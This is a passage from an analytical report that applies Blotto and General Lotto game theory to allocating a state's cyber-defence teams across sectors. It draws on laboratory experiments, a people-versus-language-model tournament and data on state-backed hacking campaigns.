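Under the larger-amount rule, three defence teams always stop two attack teams. In reality they may only make a breach less likely. The most common way to model this is the Tullock rule, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, which gives the defender a chance equal to its share of everything committed to the group:

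chance of holding group i = dᵢ/(dᵢ + aᵢ)

In 1958, Lawrence Friedman solved the game with this rule and fixed capacities. Kovenock and Roberson report that it has an equilibrium in which both sides divide their capacity in proportion to group value. With equal values, the defender puts 3 teams on every group and the attacker puts 1.8. The defender holds each group with probability 3/(3 + 1.8) = 0.625, so on average it holds about 3.1 groups and loses 1.9.

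The plan is safe even if the attacker knows it. Each additional attack team on a group adds less than the one before, so the attacker gains by spreading out:

| Groups attacked, against three defence teams on each | Attack teams on each | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.88 |

The same holds for the defender. If two groups have 3 teams each, moving a team from one to the other lowers the number of groups the state holds on average, because the fourth team adds less than the third did. Neither side needs secrecy. If the groups are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the state can announce that it will send them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 teams. It then loses 5.6 of the 15 points on average, compared with 4.5 under the larger-amount rule.

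Chance helps whichever side is weaker:

| Defence teams | Attack teams | Groups lost if the larger amount wins | Groups lost under the Tullock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Against nine attack teams, the state needs 36 teams under the Tullock rule to reduce its expected loss to one group, but only 22 or 23 under the larger-amount rule. Because the results for different groups are independent, the state can calculate the chance of losing several groups in one round. With 15 teams against 9, it loses three or more groups 28% of the time.

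If the state must hold all five groups, the even spread is still an equilibrium under the Tullock rule, but the chance of losing none is 0.625⁵, or 9.5%, compared with 1/6 under the larger-amount rule. The state needs about 61 teams, instead of 45, for an even chance of losing none. Under the Tullock rule the attacker tries every group, since each attempt might succeed. Clark and Konrad found the same pattern in 2007 for sides that pay for each unit. In a laboratory test that Kovenock and Roberson describe, attackers struck a single target more than 80% of the time when the larger amount won, as the theory predicts. Under the Tullock rule the theory predicts that attackers cover every target, but fewer than 30% did, and attackers still struck a single target almost 45% of the time.

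### Which rule suits which attack

A more general rule connects the two rules by raising both amounts to a power m, so that the chance of holding a group is dᵐ/(dᵐ + aᵐ). With m = 1 it is the Tullock rule, and as m grows it approaches the larger-amount rule.

The running example is easy to solve when m = 2. If the defender puts three teams on every group, an attack with a teams succeeds with probability a²/(a² + 9). This is never more than a/6, because (a − 3)² cannot be negative, so nine teams breach at most 1.5 groups on average. The attacker reaches 1.5 by sending three teams to each of three random groups, and by the same inequality, the defender cannot do better against that attack. The expected loss is therefore the same as when the larger amount always won, but the defender no longer has to randomise. Kovenock and Roberson similarly note that when m is above 2, a single contest in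 which both sides pay for their effort has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as under the larger-amount rule.

A state can estimate m from exercises. In the invented hospital exercise, attackers succeeded nine, five and two times in ten attempts against one, two and three defence teams. These results fit an m of about 3.3, which puts the hospitals much nearer the larger-amount rule than the Tullock rule. With one attack team worth two defence teams, the Tullock rule would predict 6.7, 5 and 4 successes. If it were true, nine or more successes against one team and two or fewer against three would occur together only about 2% of the time.

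Without such evidence, the analyst has to judge from the kind of attack. Kovenock and Roberson recommend the larger-amount rule where chance plays little part. Paarporn and Marden suggest the Tullock rule for security investment with partial gains and losses, and a version with a random winner for contests such as radio jamming, where any single attempt remains uncertain. Pal and colleagues choose the larger-amount rule for critical infrastructure because most operators have only basic security, but their evidence is conversations with companies. Applied to a state's victim groups, these arguments suggest the following:

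| Attack | What counts as a loss | Winning rule | Defender's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding websites with junk traffic | Each group separately | Larger amount wins | Random and secret |
| Mass phishing of staff | Each group separately | Tullock | Fixed, in proportion to value |
| Skilled break-in to a shared network | Any single breach | Larger amount wins | The same random amount everywhere |
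| Mass phishing to get into a shared network | Any single breach | Tullock | Fixed and even |

Junk traffic does little harm until it exceeds what a website can handle, so the outcome depends largely on which side has more capacity. With phishing, however, a rival may send thousands of messages, and better training reduces the number of people fooled without bringing it to zero.

A wrong choice costs the defender something in both directions. The table below gives the expected loss with 15 teams against 9, if the attacker knows the plan's probabilities and can divide its teams freely:

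| Defender's plan | Groups lost if the larger amount wins | Groups lost under the Tullock rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams on every group | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5-4-3-2-1, assigned by lot | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Random amounts between 0 and 6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

A government that has no idea which rule applies limits its worst case by spreading its defences evenly, but it gives up half a group if the larger-amount rule turns out to apply. The middle plan is a reasonable compromise if that rule seems somewhat more likely.

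The analyst can also adjust the larger-amount rule for groups that have their own security. A bank's security staff are not part of the state's capacity, but they give the state a head start there because the attacker has to beat the state's teams and the bank's staff together. Paarporn and Marden give a formula for the General Lotto game when head starts are proportional to group value. If each group's own staff are worth one team, the state's expected loss falls from 1.5 groups to 1.14. Adding five mobile teams instead would lower it to 1.13, so in this case fixed staff protect the groups almost as well.

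### Prevention and response

The loss also depends on how long a breach lasts, and response teams can shorten it. Paarporn and Xu, in *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, let the defender divide its capacity between preventing breaches and recovering from them. Prevention follows the Tullock rule. The expected cost is:

cost = sum over all groups of [aᵢ/(aᵢ + pᵢ)] × vᵢ × [1 + εᵢ/(δᵢ + rᵢ)]

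Here pᵢ and rᵢ are the prevention and response teams assigned to group i, vᵢ is the group's value, δᵢ is the response capacity it already has, and εᵢ is how much a shortage of responders prolongs the outage. The first bracket is the chance of a breach and the last is its average length.

Suppose that all five groups have equal value, and each already has responders worth one team. A breach lasts one week if help is unlimited and four weeks if the state sends nobody, so ε is 3. The best division of 15 teams then depends on the attacker's strength:

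| Attack teams | Response teams | Share of the 15 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.9 | 19% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 9 | 5.7 | 38% |
| 15 | 7.4 | 49% |
| 30 | 11.2 | 75% |
| 47 or more | 15 | 100% |

Against nine attack teams, this division raises the expected number of breaches from 1.9 to 2.5 but cuts the total outage from 7.5 group-weeks to 5.9. A minister who judged the state by the number of breaches would therefore prefer the plan with more total outage.

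In Paarporn and Xu's example with three targets, response also takes about 25% of the budget against a very weak attacker, even though such an attacker is easy to keep out. For some other values of δ and ε the share is zero, because a group that can already recover quickly gains little from more responders. A state therefore needs figures on its own recovery times before it uses the formula.

The model assumes that the defender cannot tell which groups the attacker has breached and so must assign its responders in advance. Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025), in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, give the defender sensors that sometimes miss a breach or raise a false alarm. They prove that the defender should spend more on prevention as the sensors become more accurate, and most when they are perfect. Accurate alarms let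 the state send responders only where it needs them, so fewer responders can do the same work and the state can shift the remaining resources to prevention.

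## What the attacker can see and who does the defending

In the basic game, both sides choose their allocations at the same time, without seeing each other's. A state's real defences only partly fit this assumption. The rival can read a published security standard and learn what a hospital must have in place. Monitoring equipment often stays in place for years, and an intruder who probes a network can find out what it covers. However, a response team can leave a bank on Monday and start work at a power company on Tuesday without any announcement.

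In *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell makes a similar distinction about protecting infrastructure against terrorism. Detecting and disrupting an operation already under way is short-run work. Hardening a site takes much longer, so attackers have time to adjust and strike where the defence is still weak.

*Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games* (2023) points out that an opponent is likely to learn over time where a defender has placed its past resources. Attackers will therefore probably find out about a team that spends a year at the same bank, even if the state never announces it.

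### What visible teams are worth

Paarporn and Marden give the General Lotto result for a defender with both visible and hidden teams. The defender first places its visible teams, and the attacker sees where they are. Both sides then allocate their remaining teams in secret. To win a group, the attacker must send more teams than the defender's visible and hidden teams there combined. The defender does best to place its visible teams in proportion to group value, as with the average hidden allocation, so five equally valued groups get the same number each.

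With P visible and H hidden defence teams against A attack teams, the result is:

share of value lost = A/(2H) × [(H + s)/(P + H + s)]², where s = √(H × (H + 2P))

This holds if P is at least A, or otherwise if H is at least 2(A − P)²/(2A − P). With no hidden teams at all, the share lost is A/P, or everything if A is larger than P. For 15 defence teams against 9 over five equal groups, the formulas give:

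| Visible teams | Hidden teams | Groups held on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.48 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.39 |
| 12 | 3 | 3.13 |
| 14 | 1 | 2.79 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.00 |

The defender loses so much in the last row because the attacker knows exactly how many teams it needs to breach each group. When the defender's amount is hidden and uniform between 0 and 6, an attack with three teams succeeds half the time. When the attacker can see that three teams defend a group, it sends very slightly more than three and always succeeds. Its nine teams then breach three groups instead of an average of 1.5.

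Earlier, a state that spread its defences evenly lost only two groups, even when the attacker expected it, because an attacker strictly limited to nine teams cannot put more than three on each of three groups. In the General Lotto game, the attacker can sometimes use slightly more than nine, which is enough to take a third group. A tenth of an extra team or slightly better hackers would have the same effect, so a state would be unwise to count on losing only two.

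*Strategic investments in multi-stage General Lotto games* (2022) reports that hidden resources are at least twice as effective as visible ones, with no upper limit on the ratio. In the example, a state would need 30 visible teams to match 15 hidden ones. The ratio is higher for a weak defender. Against nine attack teams, three hidden teams protect as much as 10.8 visible ones.

Those comparisons are between an entirely hidden and an entirely visible defence, and the table shows that a mixture does much better than they suggest. Hiding three of the 15 teams recovers most of the loss, because the attacker is again unsure of the total at every group. This matters for budgets, since fixed defences are often cheaper. Suppose a visible unit costs half as much as a hidden team, and the budget would pay for 15 hidden teams. Buying only hidden teams or only visible units loses 1.5 groups, while spending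 the same money on five hidden teams and 20 visible units loses 1.1.

### Deterrence

The attacker in these games has nine teams and gains nothing by leaving any idle, so no defence can deter it from attacking. Real rivals may have other work for their hackers. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* models an attacker who chooses how much effort to make after seeing the defence. More defence can then reduce the attacker's effort, or increase it if the attacker tries to make up for its lower chance of success.

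The state should keep the placement of its teams secret, and it can still get the deterrent effect by publishing the total. Against the hidden plan, each attack team adds 1/6 of a breach on average, so the rival needs six teams per breach. Against three visible teams per group, it needs only about three. A rival that thinks a breach is worth four teams' work would therefore attack the visible defence but not the hidden one, provided it knew the state had 15 teams.

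Some visible measures are worth having for another reason, since a hospital can only comply with a standard that it can read.

### When the attacker chooses last

*Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) studies a defender who must place its resources before the attacker decides where to strike. The solution is much simpler than in most Blotto games because the defender uses one fixed allocation instead of randomising, and that allocation is the same in every equilibrium. It makes the attacker's best target as unattractive to the attacker as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently. Among the targets that are then tied as its best, the attacker strikes the one that harms the defender least.

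The classroom game *Strategic Adjustment Activity* (2019) has the same order of moves. The defender spreads 100 units over four targets, and the attacker sees the allocation and attacks one of them. An attack on a target with x units succeeds with probability (100 − x)/100. In one version, each target is worth 2.5 points to the defender, but the four are worth 4, 8, 12 and 16 points to the attacker. If the defender puts 25 units on each, the attacker attacks the 16-point target and the defender loses 1.9 points on average.

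Powell's rule puts nothing on the first target and about 8, 38 and 54 units on the others. The attacker now expects 7.4 points from any of those three. If it strikes the last, the defender loses only 1.2 points. The defender can steer the attack there by leaving that target slightly less than the rule prescribes, which makes it slightly more attractive than the others, but this works only if the attacker can see the allocation.

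Now suppose that the rival runs one large operation with all nine teams, that the groups are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to both sides, and that the Tullock rule applies, so d defence teams leave the attacker a chance of 9/(9 + d). The state has 15 visible teams. The expected loss from a strike on each group is:

| Group | Teams in proportion to value | Points lost if struck | Teams under Powell's rule | Points lost if struck |
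|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 5 | 3.2 | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| Banks | 4 | 2.8 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Energy firms | 3 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Local government | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Small firms | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |

The rival picks the largest number in the column, so Powell's rule cuts the loss from 3.2 points to 2.6. The rule leaves two groups with no teams, which the proportional rule never does. In the General Lotto model, the attacker can win an undefended group with almost no resources while also attacking the others. A rival with a single strike has to give up attacking the hospitals to hit the small firms. The better rule for a state therefore depends on whether it expects many small intrusions or one big one.

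Whether secrecy helps the state also depends on the winning rule. Under the Tullock rule, the state again gains nothing from it. If the larger amount always won, the state could openly secure the hospitals with ten teams, but the rival would then take the banks, which are worth 4 points. If the state instead secretly drew lots for which group gets the ten teams, with odds that favour the valuable groups, it would lose 2.6 points on average.

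Powell's rule requires the state to know what the rival wants. If the state believes that the rival values the groups at 3, 6, 3, 2 and 1, the rule puts 12 teams on the banks and 1.5 each on the hospitals and energy firms. The rival then strikes the banks, and the state loses 1.7 points by its own values. If the belief is wrong and the rival attacks the hospitals, the state loses 4.3, while the plan in the table never loses more than 2.6 whatever the rival wants. Without good intelligence, planning on the state's own values is therefore the safer choice here too. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) covers a defender who is unsure which targets the attackers prefer. So does *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information*, in which the attacker sees the whole allocation but keeps its own values private.

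### Stealth

Goohs, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations*, raise two objections to using Blotto games for cyber operations. First, breaking in is rarely all or nothing, since some software flaws give an intruder full access and others give partial access or none. Second, Blotto games usually assume that both sides know the situation, but intruders work in secret, so a defender may not know which of its machines a rival controls, and checking takes effort.

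FLIP-IT, an alternative published by van Dijk and colleagues in 2013, handles secret control well. Two players fight over a machine without knowing who holds it at any moment, but the game sets no realistic limit on how much either can do. Goohs and colleagues combine the hidden control of FLIP-IT with the limited resources of Blotto. In each period the defender chooses which flaws to patch and the attacker chooses which to exploit, and neither has the resources to cover them all. Each side therefore faces a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. The two problems are linked because an exploit does not work against a patched flaw, and only the defender knows what it has patched.

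Suppose there are three flaws with hazard scores of 9, 6 and 3, and the defender can patch one while the attacker can exploit one. If the defender patches the 9, the attacker exploits the 6. If the defender foresees this and patches the 6 instead, the attacker goes back to the 9. The defender can escape this cycle by randomising. If the defender patches the 9 with probability 0.6 and the 6 with probability 0.4, the attacker can expect no more than 3.6, compared with 6 if the defender always patches the worst flaw.

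Goohs and colleagues predict that public hazard scores, such as those of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, intensify this second-guessing, because each side can use the same scores to work out the other's best list. The effect is limited because the number of lists is finite, so the chain of best replies eventually returns to an earlier list.

This reply deals better with hidden machines than with hidden strength, since the model still assumes that everyone knows what patches and attacks cost. Hidden strength matters less when the defender is clearly stronger, because the defender's best plan stays the same over a wide range of attack capacities.

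### Scouting

Information about where the other side's teams are going is worth more. Brethouwer and colleagues studied this after the Dutch defence ministry asked about drones that spot troops on their way to a battle. In their General Lotto game with scouts, only one side can scout. With probability u, it sees how much the other side has sent to a group before committing its own resources. If it sees the amount, it either matches it and wins, or sends nothing.

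Take the attacker as the side with scouts, for example because it can sometimes read the response agency's email. As long as u is below the capacity ratio of 0.6, the share of groups that it breaches is:

share breached = (capacity ratio + u)/2

With u = 0.3, that is 0.45, so the state loses 2.25 of the five groups instead of 1.5. Without scouts, the rival would need 13.5 teams to do as well. Above u = 0.6, the loss stays at about three groups, the same as when all the defence teams are visible, because nine teams are too few to exploit every sighting.

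Below that threshold, the defender's best reply is to keep the same random plan it would use against an attacker with no scouts. Above it, the defender should stop randomising and send the same number of teams every time, so that the attacker learns nothing new from a sighting.

If the defender has the scouts, it matches every attack that it sees and covers the groups at random otherwise. The attacker attacks less often but with larger forces. For several groups, Brethouwer and colleagues can give only a range in this case:

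| Chance of seeing the other side's allocation | Groups lost if the attacker has the scouts | Groups lost if the defender has the scouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.29 to 1.35 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.09 to 1.22 |
| 30% | 2.25 | 0.90 to 1.08 |

A 10% chance of advance warning is worth about two extra teams to the defender, and a 30% chance is worth between six and ten. A state that can buy either should compare those figures with the cost of intelligence. The paper generally advises buying information and strength together if information is cheap, and otherwise buying strength first and adding information once the budget is large. Its military example is Ukraine, which gets excellent intelligence from its allies but reaches a point where it lacks the forces to act on more of it.

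The model assumes that scouting works very well. A sighting reveals the exact amount, there are no false alarms, and the side that sees an attack always has time to respond. A government that often learns of an intrusion weeks after it began should therefore use a much lower u than its number of intelligence reports might suggest.

### When the groups defend themselves

So far, one state has allocated all the defence teams. But hospitals and banks often run their own security, and each cares mainly about its own losses. In their work on alliances, Kovenock and Roberson found that when the same rival attacks two such defenders, one can sometimes gain by giving part of its capacity to the other.

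Shah, Paarporn and Marden (2024), in *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, give a case that scales up neatly to whole teams. The hospitals have 4 teams for five networks, the banks have 12 teams for six networks, and the rival has 8 teams. Every network is worth the same. The rival sees any gift of teams, then divides its own between hospitals and banks as profitably as it can, and a General Lotto game follows on each side:

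| | No gift | Banks give 2 teams | Banks give 3 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack teams sent to the hospitals | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Attack teams sent to the banks | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hospital networks held, out of five | 1.58 | 2.12 | 2.42 |
| Bank networks held, out of six | 5.58 | 5.72 | 5.75 |

After giving two teams to the hospitals, the banks have fewer teams but hold more networks. Before the gift, the rival so far outnumbers the hospitals that another attack team there would win very little, so it sends some teams to the banks. Once the hospitals have 6 teams, more of their networks are contested, and an extra attack team wins more there than at the banks. The rival therefore moves its teams from the banks to the hospitals, and the banks gain more from this than they lose by giving up two teams.

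Giving away two teams helps the banks only if the rival notices. If the rival kept its old division of 6.3 and 1.7, the banks would hold 5.50 networks, fewer than before they gave the teams away. Visibility therefore helps the banks here, although it weakened the single defender.

Gifts also lose something on the way. A bank's investigators may not know hospital software, and they may need weeks of vetting. In this example, both sides can still gain as long as more than 51% of each gift arrives as useful capacity. Shah and colleagues also require that the rival was attacking both defenders beforehand, since a bank that nobody attacks has nothing to gain. (The printed version of this condition has its inequality reversed and would rule out their own example.)

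Many pairs cannot help each other in this way. *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2024) gives an example, scaled up here, in which the hospitals have 60 analysts and the banks and the rival have 100 each. If the hospitals have 12 networks and the banks 10, both gain when the banks give the hospitals 10 analysts. If the hospitals have 10 networks and the banks 12, the same gift lowers the number of networks the banks can expect to hold from 10.24 to 10.16.

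Shah and Marden propose moving networks as well as people. In the case where the gift fails, the hospitals can hand one network to the banks and receive three analysts. The hospitals then hold 4.36 networks on average instead of 4.24, although they have one fewer to defend, and the banks hold 10.66 instead of 10.24. Shah and Marden prove that some exchange of this kind helps both defenders in almost every case. A government could do the equivalent by letting a well-staffed sector take over a shared system from a weak sector and send a few staff in return.

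*A Three-Stage Colonel Blotto Game with Applications to Cyber-Physical Security* (Gupta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) models two operators of server networks who can add servers, at a rising cost, and then transfer resources to each other. A hacker sees the result and divides its effort between the two networks. For some ranges of capacity, one operator adds servers and gives resources to the other, while for others neither operator adds servers or transfers resources.

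### Why private choices go wrong

With no gift, the hospitals and banks in the first example hold 7.2 of their 11 networks between them. If a state commanded the same 16 teams and spread them in proportion to value, they would hold 8.25. The difference comes from each sector planning for itself, and it also distorts what they buy. The effect of one more team is:

| Who gets the extra team | Change in hospital networks held | Change in bank networks held | Total |
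|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | +0.19 | +0.19 | +0.37 |
| Banks | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Hospitals that pay for a team themselves receive only half of its benefit, so they will turn down some teams worth hiring. Banks have the opposite problem, because an extra team helps them mostly by shifting the rival's attacks onto hospitals. Banks would gain twice as much by paying for that team to work in the hospitals, if the rival could see it there.

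A group can also push harm onto others by giving up some of its own targets. Paarporn and Marden report that a defender never gains by openly discarding teams but can gain by surrendering targets. Suppose small firms have 3 teams for 12 networks, hospitals have 5 teams for 40, and the rival has 10 teams. If the small firms abandon two networks, the rival shifts some of its effort to the hospitals, and the small firms hold 6.24 networks instead of 6.14. The hospitals lose another 1.2, so a government that cared about both groups would not allow the trade.

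Measures that protect everyone are the most underfunded when potential victims choose their own defences. Powell's 2007 paper includes spending on intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protects all the sites at once if it succeeds. A bank that paid for such work would bear the whole cost but get only a fraction of the benefit, which is a good reason for the state to pay for it.

Knowledge of software flaws raises the same problem between states. In Benkő and Biczók (2024), *The Cyber Alliance Game*, two opposing states belong to different alliances, and each state may discover a new flaw. It can use the flaw alone to attack or share it with its allies for a reward. If a successful attack is worth 1 and p is one state's chance of making the discovery, the game's payoffs imply that both states will share only if that state's reward is at least p and the other's is at least 1 −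 p. The more capable state therefore needs a larger reward. Two equally skilled states each need half the value of an attack, while a state with an 80% chance of discovery needs 0.8. Even a shared flaw may stay open, because the allies can exploit it themselves instead of reporting it to the software's maker.

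## Comparing the game's advice with observed behaviour

The plans in the earlier sections limit the state's loss against any rival, including one that makes no mistakes. Real rivals may be more predictable, and a defender who knew where the next attack would fall could do better than this guarantee. Whether a state should depart from the plans depends on how opponents choose their targets. Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence, because the experimenter sees both sides' allocations in every round.

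### Students with unequal budgets

*An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011) tested Roberson's solution at the same capacity ratio as the running example, 0.6. In the experiment, 128 Purdue University students played in pairs over eight boxes, one student with 200 tokens and the other with 120. For 15 rounds, whoever put more tokens in a box won it, and ties went to the student with 200. For another 15 rounds the Tullock rule applied, so extra tokens only improved the odds of winning a box.

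| | Predicted share of boxes | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Larger amount wins, 200 tokens | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Larger amount wins, 120 tokens | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Tullock rule, 200 tokens | 0.625 | 0.64 |
| Tullock rule, 120 tokens | 0.375 | 0.36 |

The match is weaker evidence of good play than it looks. When the stronger side plays its equilibrium strategy, as in the running example, the weaker side does equally well with any allocation that uses all its tokens and puts no more than 50 in one box. The shares would therefore match the prediction even if the weaker side chose badly.

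The allocations are a better test, and they support the theory's main predictions under the larger-amount rule. Students with 200 tokens usually put something in every box, while students with 120 often left some boxes empty. Only 0.5% of the amounts exceeded 50 tokens. However, the stronger side's amounts varied less than predicted, with a standard deviation of 11 to 12.5 tokens per box instead of 14.4. The stronger side also put about 26 tokens on average in each of the first four boxes and 24 in each of the last four, although the boxes were identical. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest this may be because the cursor started in the first box.

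The students were more predictable over time than across boxes. Half of the sessions matched each student with a new opponent in every round, and the other half kept the same pairs throughout. The stronger side left the amount in a box unchanged from one round to the next 52% of the time when opponents changed, but only 18% of the time in fixed pairs. For the weaker side, the figures were 36% and 24%. Students with changing opponents also tended to put slightly more in a box they had just won, but those in fixed pairs did not. In fixed pairs, students who varied their amounts more from round to round won more boxes, up to a point.

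A national response agency and a hostile intelligence service face each other repeatedly, so the rival has time to notice any habit in the agency's roster. The rival may also drop its own habits once the state starts to act on them. A ransomware gang that moves from country to country is more like a student who plays changing opponents, and may keep its habits for longer.

Students made a different mistake under the Tullock rule. In equilibrium, the stronger side puts 25 tokens in each box and the weaker side puts 15. Fewer than half of the students' amounts equalled these figures, and practice barely helped. Students who spread their tokens unevenly won fewer boxes. A state that randomises its defences against mass phishing could make the same mistake.

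### The plan that beat the crowd

Arad and Rubinstein (2012) ran an online tournament in which each player divided 120 troops among six battlefields. A tied battlefield counted as lost for both sides. *Colonel Blotto's Top Secret Files*, an earlier version of the study, reports 6,500 participants from two different populations.

The most common entry put 20 troops on every field. Other popular ones were 30 on four fields, 24 on five, 40 on three, and five fields with 21 and one with 15. The winning entry had portions of 31, 31, 31, 23, 2 and 2. The table gives the average number of fields that it wins against the popular entries, if the order of the portions is random, and compares it with an equilibrium strategy that gives each field any number from 0 to 40 with equal probability:

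| Opponent's portions | Fields won by the winning entry | Fields won by the equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 20-20-20-20-20-20 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 30-30-30-30-0-0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 21-21-21-21-21-15 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 24-24-24-24-24-0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 40-40-40-0-0-0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 120-0-0-0-0-0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 31-31-31-23-2-2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The equilibrium strategy wins an average of 2.9 fields against almost any strategy. It gains nothing when many players favour an even spread, and a player who used it would finish in the middle of the ranking. The winning entry does much better against these players but would do badly if many others copied it.

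Most of the popular entries are reasonable plans, but the crowd was beatable because so many people chose the same few. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski simulated two players who repeatedly chose the best reply to all of the other's past moves. After 50 million rounds, the players were mixing 11,008 of the 436,140 possible patterns. Eight of the nine most popular entries in the real tournament were among the 30 patterns the simulated players used most. The exception was putting all 120 troops on one field, which no equilibrium strategy does. The winning entry ranked only 272nd by simulated use.

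Nobody can consider 436,140 patterns one by one. Arad and Rubinstein, in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, argue that people decide separately on each feature of a plan, such as how many fields to concentrate on, and try to stay a step ahead of their opponents on each one. Arad and Penczynski, in *Multi-dimensional reasoning in competitive resource allocation games*, tested this by having teams of two discuss their choice in writing before they played. The messages showed that the vast majority of players thought in terms of features. An intelligence analyst predicting a rival's attacks should therefore look for stable features, such as the number of sectors it attacks at once, before forecasting its exact allocation.

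### People against language models

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran similar tournaments with people and language models. Each entry divided 100 campaign trips among nine states of an imaginary country, and every entry played every other entry once. In each match, the candidate with more trips to a state won that state, and the candidate with more states won one point. In the first tournament, 205 people competed with each other. The second added one entry from each of several models, and the third had 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 models.

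People took all of the top ten places in both tournaments that included models. In the third tournament, people won an average of 4.63 states per match, and models won 4.37. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people use better-judged rules of thumb, while models rely on stereotyped plans.

Their own scores complicate the headline. The 414 entries in the third tournament shared 85,491 points, and the models' published scores account for about 36,300 of them. That leaves an average of 238 points for people and 175 for models. But the models differed enormously:

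| Entry | Average points, out of a possible 413 |
|---|---|
| Best person | 357 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 294 |
| Grok 4 | 291 |
| GPT-5 | 277 |
| o3 | 268 |
| Qwen3-Max | 238 |
| Average person | 238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 178 |
| Average model entry | 175 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 |

The four strongest models comfortably beat the average person, but small, older models pulled the models' average down. Entries closed in November 2025, so even the strongest models tested are a year behind those a rival can use now. Each model answered a single prompt, without practice rounds or feedback.

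Many of the weaker entries left at least one trip unused, a simple error. Dagaev and colleagues sort the plans by how many states receive more than 11 trips, from one to eight. These categories cover only 72.5% of the models' plans in the third tournament. The remaining plans, about 57, must have no state with more than 11 trips. Nine states with 11 trips each use only 99 of the 100 trips, so each of these plans left at least one unused. Only about four people did the same.

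The most successful kind of plan put more than 11 trips into each of exactly five "strong" states and a few into each of the others. In the third tournament, about 48% of people chose a plan with five strong states, compared with 19% of the models' entries. People with five strong states scored 34 to 44 more points than people with only one, depending on the tournament. This kind of plan suits a game won by taking five of nine states, but it is poor advice for a government that suffers a loss for every group it fails to protect. The tournament also rewarded guessing what other entrants would do, since each entry was one fixed plan that nobody could study in advance.

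People hardly changed their plans when the models joined, although the best plan depends on the opponents. One entry, 2-16-1-17-23-16-2-22-1, finished third, third and second in the three tournaments.

In the third tournament, 85% of the models' amounts ended in 0, 1 or 2, and 43% ended in 1, compared with 18.5% of people's. An official who asks a chatbot for a random roster is therefore likely to get one of a few common patterns, and a rival can ask the same chatbot the same question. Computing the probabilities and making the draw with a random number generator is much safer.

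### How state-backed attackers choose victims

If all groups are worth the same, a weaker attacker in equilibrium picks its targets by lot. Real campaigns by state-backed hackers look different. Hagen, in *The APT Paradox*, collected 60 publicly reported campaigns from January 2024 to July 2025 that met a definition based on state backing or comparable capability, persistence and skill:

| Country | Campaigns | Sectors with the most campaigns |
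|---|---|---|
| Russia | 17 | Government and diplomacy (6) |
| China | 16 | Government (7), telecommunications (4) |
| North Korea | 15 | Technology (5), defence (4), finance (4), energy (4) |
| Iran | 9 | Government and diplomacy (4), telecommunications (3) |

Three other campaigns had unknown or criminal origins. Hagen found no Russian campaigns against finance or health care. If Russian hackers had attacked finance as often as North Korean ones did, in 4 campaigns out of 15, the chance of seeing no finance attacks in Russia's 17 campaigns would be about one in 200. The countries evidently want different things, and Hagen found that attackers kept to the same sectors for all 18 months.

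This contradicts the equal-value solution but not the game. When the sides value the groups differently, the attacker favours some of them in equilibrium, like the rival in the earlier example, which cared most about the banks. Such a rival could draw lots every week and still show a stable preference over 18 months.

To tell whether an attacker chooses targets by habit or at random, an analyst would need to know whether last month's target helps to predict this month's. Hagen's totals by country and sector don't show this. The best hint concerns Iran, whose campaigns cluster around events in its region. Random choice would not produce this pattern, so a state in a dispute with Iran has some reason to strengthen its government and telecommunications networks when tension rises.

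In 24 of the 60 campaigns, the attackers first got in by deceiving people, while only five began with a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The Tullock winning rule is probably the better fit where deception is the main way in, but the attackers' later work inside a network may follow the larger-amount rule.

### What the records leave out

Hagen's data includes only campaigns that gained a foothold and were later discovered, so it omits attacks that failed at the first step and those that nobody has noticed. These gaps can badly mislead a defender. Suppose the state plays 4-4-3-2-2 every week and the rival sends three teams each to the hospitals, the banks and the small firms. Only the small firms fall, so the rival appears in the record to target nothing else. If the state then moves two teams from the hospitals to the small firms, the same attack breaches the hospitals.

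Security companies discovered most of the campaigns, and they see only their customers' networks. Hagen expects them to miss attacks in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia, and in sectors that run old equipment. Banks buy far more security monitoring than most hospitals, so the absence of Russian campaigns from finance is more believable than their absence from health care.

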